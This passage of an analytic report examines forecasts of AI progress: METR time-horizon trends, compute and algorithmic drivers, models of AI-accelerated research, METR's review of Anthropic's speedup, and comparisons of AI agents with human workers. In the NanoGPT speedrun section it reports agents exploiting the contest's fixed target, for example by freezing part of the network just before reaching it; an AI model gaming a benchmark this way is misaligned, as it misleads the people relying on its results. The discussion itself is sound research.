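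Thomas Kwa of METR objected that Moss had left out the earliest models, and that most of the alternatives would fit the series since 2019 badly. Moss repeated the analysis with all the data, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. The longer series has a visible kink around 2024 that none of these smooth curves captures. A fifth curve, which reached infinity at a finite date, was not useful for forecasting because the data hardly changed Moss's initial assumption about the date.

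With the straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7–5.1), much faster than METR's original estimate of seven months. The power law steepened, so Moss found no support for this kind of gradual slowdown. A ceiling remained possible. This supports the broader claim by Ge and colleagues that the data alone cannot exclude a plateau, although their own ceiling was too low.

Moss also questioned METR's 80% horizons. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and a system that succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty does worse on a random task of that length, because the hard tasks lower its success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Allowing for this delays when the straight line reaches a month at 80% success, from February 2029 to October 2030. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's method already accounts for most of the effect, since METR fits its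 curve to all the tasks of each length. Barry's model, which also allows for the effect, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. They disagree mostly about the curve's height rather than its shape.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves by how well they forecast data left out of the fit, which is a stricter test than goodness of fit. The researchers fitted each curve to data from models released up to some date, checked its forecasts for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated.

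They tested eight curves. One was a straight line, another was a straight line with at most one break, and a third was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five steepened continuously, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They applied all eight to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematical benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools.

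Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. For the other three, the two separate lines gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

METR's own figures also point to acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes 95% intervals of 162–223 days for the doubling time since 2019 and 107–161 days for the doubling time since 2023. The intervals do not overlap, even though the data since 2019 include all the models from the data since 2023.

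Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both attribute the recent gains to reasoning models, but Ge and colleagues model reasoning as an S-curve that will soon flatten, while Epoch AI's two lines represent it as a permanent change of slope. Epoch AI's tests cannot settle this, because none of the eight curves has a ceiling and the forecasts cover at most a year. In the long term, the two lines also differ from the steepening curves, because on the two lines time horizons now grow exponentially with a new, shorter doubling time, while on the steepening curves the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

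The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because companies have not trained models for its restrictive conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect.

The faster rise in Anthropic's index since October 2025 may be a further acceleration. Infobae gives a 95% interval of 1.5–2.8 times the earlier rate. METR warned that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look fast. The estimate also relies on unreleased models. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. A jump and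 a faster rate look similar for the first few models, but a jump raises later forecasts by a fixed amount rather than a growing one.

### Faster than exponential

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research work during 2027. The group's forecasts allow for time horizons to grow faster than exponentially.

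Suppose that the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction s less time than the last. The time needed for n doublings is

T·(1 − (1 − s)^n)/s

As n increases, the total time approaches T/s months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling of four months. After fourteen doublings, the horizon is about 131 years of work, at 2,000 hours a year.

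| Reduction in each doubling time | Months to 128 hours | Months to 131 years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 12.0 | 56 | never |
| 5% | 11.4 | 41 | 80 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 31 | 40 |
| 15% | 10.3 | 24 | 27 |

A 10% reduction shortens the first three doublings by only about five weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon, but it shortens fourteen doublings by two years. The AI Futures Project's dates are therefore very sensitive to a number that the data barely constrain.

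One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that people can complete projects of almost any length if they have enough time. An AI system that could do everything a person can would then have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if AI ever becomes that capable, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The argument is sound if the premise is true, but it doesn't establish when growth would speed up, which could be at a horizon of a week or a century.

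Cotra gives a more specific reason to expect it soon. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. But a team can split a month-long software project into parts, and years of work almost always consist of smaller projects. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing the parts. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project into parts that need no knowledge of the whole might take two months.

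A colleague of Cotra's suggests measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. For short tasks the two times are about the same, but a project that takes one person a year might take a team a month. If team time is the better measure, horizons measured in one person's time could soon grow faster than exponentially even if AI ability rises at a steady rate.

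Evidence from 2026 about the AI Futures Project's forecasts is mixed. Naam compares them with OpenAI's records of how its own researchers use AI. In those records, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend implied, and the gap was widening. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, taking METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI research was already going about twice as fast, several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

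Naam's comparison and Anthropic's report could both be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic's index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. A company's models could improve quickly on these while the length of the messy real projects they can finish grows slowly. Naam's comparison tests the forecast task lengths more directly, although it covers only four months at one company. Anthropic's report is more relevant to the scenario's claim that AI would speed up AI research.

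### When a trend will end

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, accepts in Astral Codex Ten that every exponential eventually flattens, but he objects to assuming that the flattening is about to start. He cites the United Nations, which repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would soon level off in countries where they kept falling. He also cites energy forecasters, who predicted year after year that new solar installations would stop growing, though they kept growing. His main example is the S-curve by Ge and colleagues. The next model released after their analysis far exceeded that curve.

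In his view, anyone who says that AI will stop short of some dangerous level has to explain what drives progress and why it will run out, including obvious factors such as the growth of data centres. Otherwise, they have to treat AI as a mystery and accept Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

Alexander chose examples in which forecasters predicted a slowdown too early. Other forecasters have extended exponentials too far, and he mentions one such case, the airspeed record. His examples make a good case against assuming that a trend is about to slow, but they don't show how often trends slow after lasting a given time.

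The estimate from Lindy's law also depends on when the trend began. Alexander's 22% chance that the AI trend will end within two years assumes that it began in 2019. Neural networks date from the 1950s, and a 70-year trend would have a 3% chance of ending within two years. Alexander says the relevant period is the time since the trend last changed. If Epoch AI is right that it changed in 2024, the trend was two years old when he wrote, and the chance that it will change again within two years is 50%, though that change could be a further acceleration.

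The law also assumes that people come across a trend at a random point in its life, but they may pay most attention when its yearly gains are largest. On an S-curve, those gains peak at the inflection point, so a trend that everyone is talking about may be nearer its end than its age suggests.

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who expect AI progress to stop, but predicting continued growth is also a large claim. METR's series has covered about 15 doublings, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching Moss's threshold of 125 years would take about 14 more doublings, or five years at one every 4.3 months. Under Lindy's law, the trend has a 58% chance of lasting those five years if it began in 2019 and a 29% chance if it began in 2024.

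Alexander recommends the law only to people who know nothing about the causes of a trend. Forecasters know some of the causes of AI progress, including how fast companies are building data centres and roughly what those centres cost.

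## What drives AI progress and whether the drivers can last

AI developers make progress by using more computing power, or compute, and by getting more out of it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates three yearly growth rates and multiplies them.

| Driver | Growth per year | How long the trend has lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5-fold | six decades |
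| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5-fold | about a decade |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold, perhaps 6-fold | about a decade |
| All three (effective compute) | about 10-fold | |

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2012 a program called AlexNet set a record in image recognition, and the compute needed to match it has since fallen by a factor of about three each year. Estimates for language models are similar or higher but cover fewer years, and one based on many benchmarks is a factor of six a year. Most of the improvement comes from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. The table has no separate row for research labour because its results appear in better algorithms and chips.

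The first two rates multiply to 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs. All three multiply to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 to be cautious. With the sixfold estimate for algorithms, the product would be 22.5, twice as high, and total growth over four years would be 16 times as large.

### Returns to compute

When effective compute grows exponentially, capability grows linearly if it rises with the logarithm of compute, and exponentially if it is proportional to compute. Genewein and colleagues think either outcome, or anything in between, is possible.

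The two main measures of AI capability illustrate both cases. The Epoch Capabilities Index has gained about 15 points a year, and time horizons have doubled about every four months, which is eightfold a year. If effective compute C grows 11.25-fold a year and accounts for all this progress, then

index = constant + 6.2·ln C

time horizon = constant × C^0.86

Doubling effective compute adds 4.3 points to the index and makes the time horizon 1.8 times as long. The index therefore rises with the logarithm of effective compute, while the time horizon grows nearly in proportion to it. If one of the drivers stops, progress on both measures slows by the same proportion.

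| Drivers that continue | Growth in effective compute | Index points a year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 11.25-fold | 15 | 4 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 9.3 | 6.4 months |
| Chips and spending | 3.75-fold | 8.2 | 7.3 months |
| Chips only | 1.5-fold | 2.5 | 24 months |

If spending stopped growing, AI would still improve at 62% of the present rate, or 71% if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers test new algorithms by training models, so having less new compute for experiments would slow algorithmic progress too.

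The cost of work that AI can already do would keep falling in any case. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed workload at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The prices developers charge for a given benchmark score have fallen even faster, by 5- to 13-fold a year, partly because they compete on price.

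### What spending must do by 2030

Chips improve 1.5-fold a year, so developers must multiply their spending by 2.5 each year to keep compute growing 3.75-fold a year. The table's starting figure of $100 billion is arbitrary.

| Year | Compute per dollar | Yearly spending | Compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | $100 billion | 1 |
| 2027 | 1.5 | $250 billion | 3.8 |
| 2028 | 2.3 | $625 billion | 14 |
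| 2029 | 3.4 | $1.6 trillion | 53 |
| 2030 | 5.1 | $3.9 trillion | 198 |

Spending grows 39-fold in four years to $3.9 trillion, roughly an eighth of annual US economic output. An industry that started at $500 billion would need $19.5 trillion in 2030, nearly two-thirds of that output, and it is hard to see who would provide it. A single company could continue the trend for longer by taking market share from its rivals or by using a larger share of its chips for one training run, but neither share can exceed 100%.

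Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI progress might continue at its recent pace until the end of the decade without major obstacles, which would make effective compute a thousand times as large. Developers could reach that total even if spending grew much more slowly, by only 25% a year, because a thousandfold increase in four years is 5.6-fold a year and chips and algorithms already contribute 4.5-fold. This again assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate even though compute for experiments grows more slowly.

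### Power, memory chips and money

More money buys more compute only if electricity and chips are available. If compute per watt improves as fast as compute per dollar, power use must also grow 2.5-fold a year. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. At this rate, its 2030 equivalent would need 39 gigawatts, more than the whole United Kingdom uses on average. Developers can split a training run across several sites, but they still need the same total power, and power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

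AI processors also need fast memory, nearly all of which comes from three manufacturers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. AI companies can get more for a while by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Suppose they buy 10% of the world's memory chips, their demand grows 2.5-fold a year and total production grows 20% a year. Their share reaches 21% after one year, 43% after two and 90% after three. After that, even higher bids can't make their supply grow much faster than total production until the manufacturers finish new factories.

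Investors will pay for all this only as long as they expect AI revenue to repay them. If they stopped increasing their spending, the stock of hardware would immediately grow much more slowly. When spending grows 2.5-fold each year, the latest year accounts for 60% of all spending to date. If spending then stays level, the total grows by 60% in the next year instead of 150%, then by 38% and 27% in the two years after that.

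Developers may also run short of good training data. Genewein and colleagues expect that developers could overcome this shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world.

### When AI helps with the research

Algorithmic progress depends on research, and AI now does some of that research. As in other fields, improvements may get harder to find. A simple way to write this, with A for algorithmic efficiency and E for research effort, is

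growth rate of A = c·E/A^β

where c is a constant and β describes how quickly the problems get harder. For computer chips, each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the last, which corresponds to a β of about 0.19. Suppose now that better AI multiplies the work of a research team, so that E = N·A^θ. N stands for the researchers and their computers, and θ for how strongly better AI raises their output. Then

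growth rate of A = c·N·A^(θ − β)

With N constant, growth is exponential if θ equals β, because A cancels out of the right-hand side. If θ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next and growth is faster than exponential. If θ is smaller, the growth rate falls over time.

For example, suppose the first doubling of A takes a year and each doubling requires 20% more work than the one before. The table shows what happens if each doubling also makes the team 10%, 20% or 30% more productive.

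| Productivity gain per doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 months | 26 months | 15 years | 52 years |
| 20% | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 30% | 11 months | 6 months | 7 years | 10 years |

After two doublings, the three cases differ by only a month or two, so early data would hardly distinguish them.

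Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably if the company keeps hiring and buying computers. If N grows at a rate n and θ is smaller than β, the growth rate of A settles at n/(β − θ). With n at 20% a year and β at 0.4, that is 50% a year if AI does not help (θ = 0) and 100% if θ is 0.2. In the second case AI has doubled the pace, but progress would still fade if N stopped growing, so a doubling does not show that a company's AI can keep the process going.

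The benefit of AI labour also depends on whether labour can replace compute. Suppose a team has a fixed amount of compute, and AI multiplies its labour L. Both formulas below give a research effort of 1 when L is 1.

| Labour (L) | Effort if compute is hard to replace, 2/(1/L + 1) | Effort if compute is easier to replace, (½√L + ½)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
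| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |

In the middle column, effort can never exceed 2, because experiments limit it. In the last column, it has no limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted formulas of this kind to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could readily replace compute in one version, but not in the other, which allowed for the growing scale of the largest models. With data on only four companies over eleven years, they could not tell which version was right.

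### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More direct evidence on this feedback comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it, holding about fifteen interviews and examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

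Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that was not already public, and it removed most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to make faster progress. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

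METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Not everyone on the team agreed. The main published evidence is that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

The 95% interval of 1.5–2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that three of the unreleased models behind the estimate finished training between July and October. Without the newest models, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of 1.7, according to Infobae.

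METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then on a simple reading it would have reached only 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI contributes mostly by assisting researchers. It cannot yet do the most important parts of model training by itself, though staff described early signs that it soon might.

The result surprised some specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to the blog thezvi. Anthropic's own estimate had been close to METR's figure for months. In August it reported publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and METR derived 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from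 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### AI, other inputs or a slow start

Rising inputs can explain why AI keeps improving, but an acceleration needs another explanation. Based on the figures above, compute that grows at a constant rate adds the same number of index points every year. The index rises faster only if some input grows faster or developers use their inputs better. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up, which rules out the simplest explanation based on inputs. Anthropic could still have hired more researchers or given them more compute for experiments. METR saw some of the relevant data, but outsiders cannot check how much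 these inputs contributed.

Discoveries can also speed up progress without help from AI. Epoch AI connects the faster progress since 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which people invented. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. The timing therefore suggests that the acceleration came first from new methods and more recently from AI assistance.

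Some of the acceleration in Anthropic's scores may come from a slow start. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR could not decide between two explanations. Anthropic's scores before October 2025 may have understated its progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own series may be the better guide.

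In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. They reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's.

Even if the 12-fold gain staff reported were accurate, it would not imply much further acceleration. In the table above, 12 times as much labour raises research effort to 1.8 if compute is hard to replace, close to the speedup METR observed. Effort is then already near its limit of 2, and even better AI would hardly help until the company bought more computers. If compute is easier to replace, a 3.3-fold gain in labour is enough to double research effort, and further gains would keep adding to it. A modest productivity gain would therefore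 leave more room for acceleration than the 12-fold gain.

Code output is a more objective measure, but also a poor one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, but AI-written code may well be longer than necessary, which would lower the estimate. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

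Outsiders question both the size of such figures and what they mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier report of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, that gain would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, in meetings and planning as well as coding. The post calls this very unlikely. Respondents to a survey on AI use by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

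The productivity evidence supports METR's view that AI contributes to the acceleration, but it is too weak to confirm a share of 80%. The fall from 1.9 to 1.4 is a good reason to suspect that the acceleration is less than a doubling.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

METR economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors study this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two of them summarise in a note for METR (2026). They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to feedback strong enough for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. Instead, they ask whether the feedback is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration".

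They break the overall feedback into separate effects. The most uncertain is how much improved models speed up algorithmic progress, which θ represents in the formula above. An acceleration could begin and then fade if researchers lacked data or the compute to train models, run them and do experiments. AI could also become better at research without improving as much at other work. The two authors find none of these reasons for doubt overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their numerical estimates as a very loose first draft, so the paper is more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting a date.

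Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a reason to be careful about early gains from AI agents. They compare an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples but so far reaches only the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison is right, each new model will bring a burst of easy improvements, and running more copies of it will soon add little. The process continues only if those improvements help the company build a model that can find harder improvements. A company that released better models every few months could then progress quickly for a year while depending on its human researchers for all the difficult steps.

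METR's findings are compatible with this account, since AI's largest contributions at Anthropic still come through human researchers. METR saw no significant limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Progress could also continue for a year without self-sustaining feedback, if Anthropic kept adding researchers and computers fast enough.

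A single year of progress at twice the earlier rate is consistent with both weak feedback, which will settle at a new pace, and strong feedback, which will keep accelerating. Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing, over several generations of models, the rate of algorithmic progress with the number of researchers and the compute they used. Cunningham and his co-authors published a list of data they would like AI companies to release. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them along with other figures.

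## Whether AI is a dominant improvement on human work

AI may make researchers more productive without being a dominant improvement on the researchers themselves. To be a dominant improvement, an AI system working in a skilled person's place would have to be at least as good on quality, reliability, cost, speed and the handling of long or unclear tasks, and better on at least one. Current systems are usually faster and cheaper per attempt. Their performance on the other criteria depends on the task, above all on its length and how easily someone can check the answer.

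### The budget at which people become the better buy

Comparing one AI attempt with one human attempt puts AI at a disadvantage, because AI could make many attempts for what an engineer is paid for an afternoon's work. METR (2026) therefore compares AI agents and human experts on equal budgets. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agents achieve more than the experts below that budget and less above it.

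METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six records it could check. That gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost of each 1% hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which surprised METR because improvements usually get harder to find.

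Six AI models then worked alone from a record set in March 2026. Each had 32 graphics processors and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. The apparent gains from two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved on the starting record's speed by about 1.5% and 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a 4% improvement.

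The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. In the table, the speed-up at each horizon is the horizon divided by that price.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Speed-up there | Horizon, GPT-5.5 | Speed-up there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.1% | $160 | 0.2% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

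If people are cheaper than METR estimates, the agents are worth using for only the first hundred dollars or so. If people cost four times as much, the horizons also grow about fourfold, but the speed-up barely changes, because the agents have nearly stopped finding improvements by then. METR probably underestimated the human cost, because it left out the research papers that contributors drew on and about 500 further hours that one contributor had spent thinking and talking about ideas. The stall at 1–1.5% is therefore more certain than any of the dollar figures.

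A manager should switch from the agent to people before spending reaches the horizon. Suppose an agent finds a 1% speed-up for its first $1,000 and needs another $2,300 to reach 1.32%, where its average cost matches the $2,500 that people charge for each 1%. People would charge only $800 for that last 0.32%, so the manager should switch to them after the first $1,000. By then the agent has saved $1,500 compared with hiring people, which is less than half of its $3,300 horizon.

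The agents' improvements were also of lower quality. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of their ideas, and those ideas accounted for 60% of the speed-up from Claude Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" that would be of little use for other models. Some changes took advantage of the contest ending at a set target, for example by freezing part of the network just before reaching it.

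The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which were already available. Stronger models have come out since. The test also leaves out people working with AI, which is the usual arrangement in AI companies. A good researcher with an agent should do better than either alone, although METR cites its own earlier experiment in which people did worse with AI than without it.

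### Finished work for clients

The speedrun covers one narrow kind of engineering. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. The tasks took a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

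An 83% rate of wins and ties is close to dominance on quality for short, clearly described assignments. But the remaining 17% matters to a buyer who cannot tell in advance which results will be worse than human work. GDPval also gives the AI the full brief and all the files at the start, so it does not test whether the AI can find out what a client wants.

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety used a stricter standard in the Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025. They took 240 paid freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and game design, and asked whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The median project had taken a freelancer more than 11 hours. The best agent at launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. That score predates every 2026 model, so it doesn't show what AI can do now. It does show that two tests of the same generation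 of models can give very different results. The freelance projects were longer, many required the AI to inspect images or moving objects, and an incomplete result counted as a failure even if most of it was good.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

The tasks that AI companies' staff give to agents every day are a more natural sample than benchmarks, whose designers choose tasks that they can score. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of its staff's research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

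Success varies as much by kind of task as by task length. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's report of 18 November, two of them as reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
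| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Task length may explain part of this spread, if monitoring and answering questions tend to be shorter jobs. But broader categories show a similar order. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, between August and October agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

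None of these success rates was published with a human rate on the same tasks, which we need to judge whether the agents are a dominant improvement. People also fail at some tasks, because they misunderstand the instructions or the task turns out to be impossible. A person who fully completed 90% of the same two-to-four-hour tasks would be far more reliable than the agents, while one who completed 55% would be only slightly more reliable.

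The sample is also not random, because researchers decide what to delegate. Suppose a model completes 90% of routine tasks and 30% of hard ones, and researchers give it four routine tasks for each hard one. It succeeds 78% of the time. A better model completes 95% and 45%, so researchers give it as many hard tasks as routine ones, and its success rate drops to 70%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents longer and more complex work, which would mean the figures understate progress. The figures could also overstate progress if researchers have learned which tasks suit an agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain.

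### Naam's sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that time horizons from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours).

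His figure for OpenAI is already more generous than the raw data, because he raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to the size of this adjustment. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent that completed 72% of all tasks would have completed 80% of the possible ones. If a fifth were impossible, even a perfect worker could score at most 80% on the raw data. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, because a few impossible tasks have less effect on a rate that is already low.

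Fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks provides a rough check. Placing the groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints) gives the first two rows below. The last row shows the result if the curve was instead equally steep in both months.

| Horizon calculated from OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
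| 80%, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80%, one shared slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The calculation supports Naam on the level of the 80% horizon, which is under half an hour in October on either assumption, even though the calculation makes no allowance for impossible tasks. His claim that the horizon has grown slowly is less certain. Both groups of tasks have success rates below 50%, so the 80% horizon is an extrapolation to much shorter tasks, and a small change in slope changes the doubling time from 19 months to 3.5. Success rates on short tasks are better evidence. Using OpenAI's month-by-month figures, Naam found that the 80% horizon had grown slowly since June. But at 50% success, the length of real tasks seems to have grown nearly as fast as the benchmarks imply. Google's chart covers only one period, so it cannot show growth.

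Part of the gap in level comes from how METR times its tasks. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project, as OpenAI's researchers do, might be much quicker. Naam accepts that this could make benchmark times up to ten times as long. Dividing his gaps by ten leaves 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google. At one doubling every four months, that is seven or eight months of progress, compared with 20 or 21 months for the full gaps. But ten is the upper end of the estimate, so more of the gap could be real.

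One reason a gap would remain, according to Lee, is that real tasks connect with other tasks, their goals change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. METR's tasks have none of these complications. An engineer who asks an agent to "make the evaluation faster" may reject a correct program because it breaks something the request did not mention. The program would count as a failure in OpenAI's data, though it might pass a benchmark.

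### Price per token and price per finished task

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen many times over. But buyers want finished tasks. The cost of one successful result is

cost per success = (tokens × price per token + cost of checking)/success rate

A lower price per token does not necessarily make a result cheaper, because newer models often write far more tokens while they reason. In the invented example below, the price per token halves but the cost of an attempt rises by half.

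| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 2 million | 6 million |
| Cost of an attempt | $20 | $30 |
| Success rate | 25% | 50% |
| Cost per success, no checking | $80 | $60 |
| Cost per success, $50 of checking per attempt | $280 | $160 |

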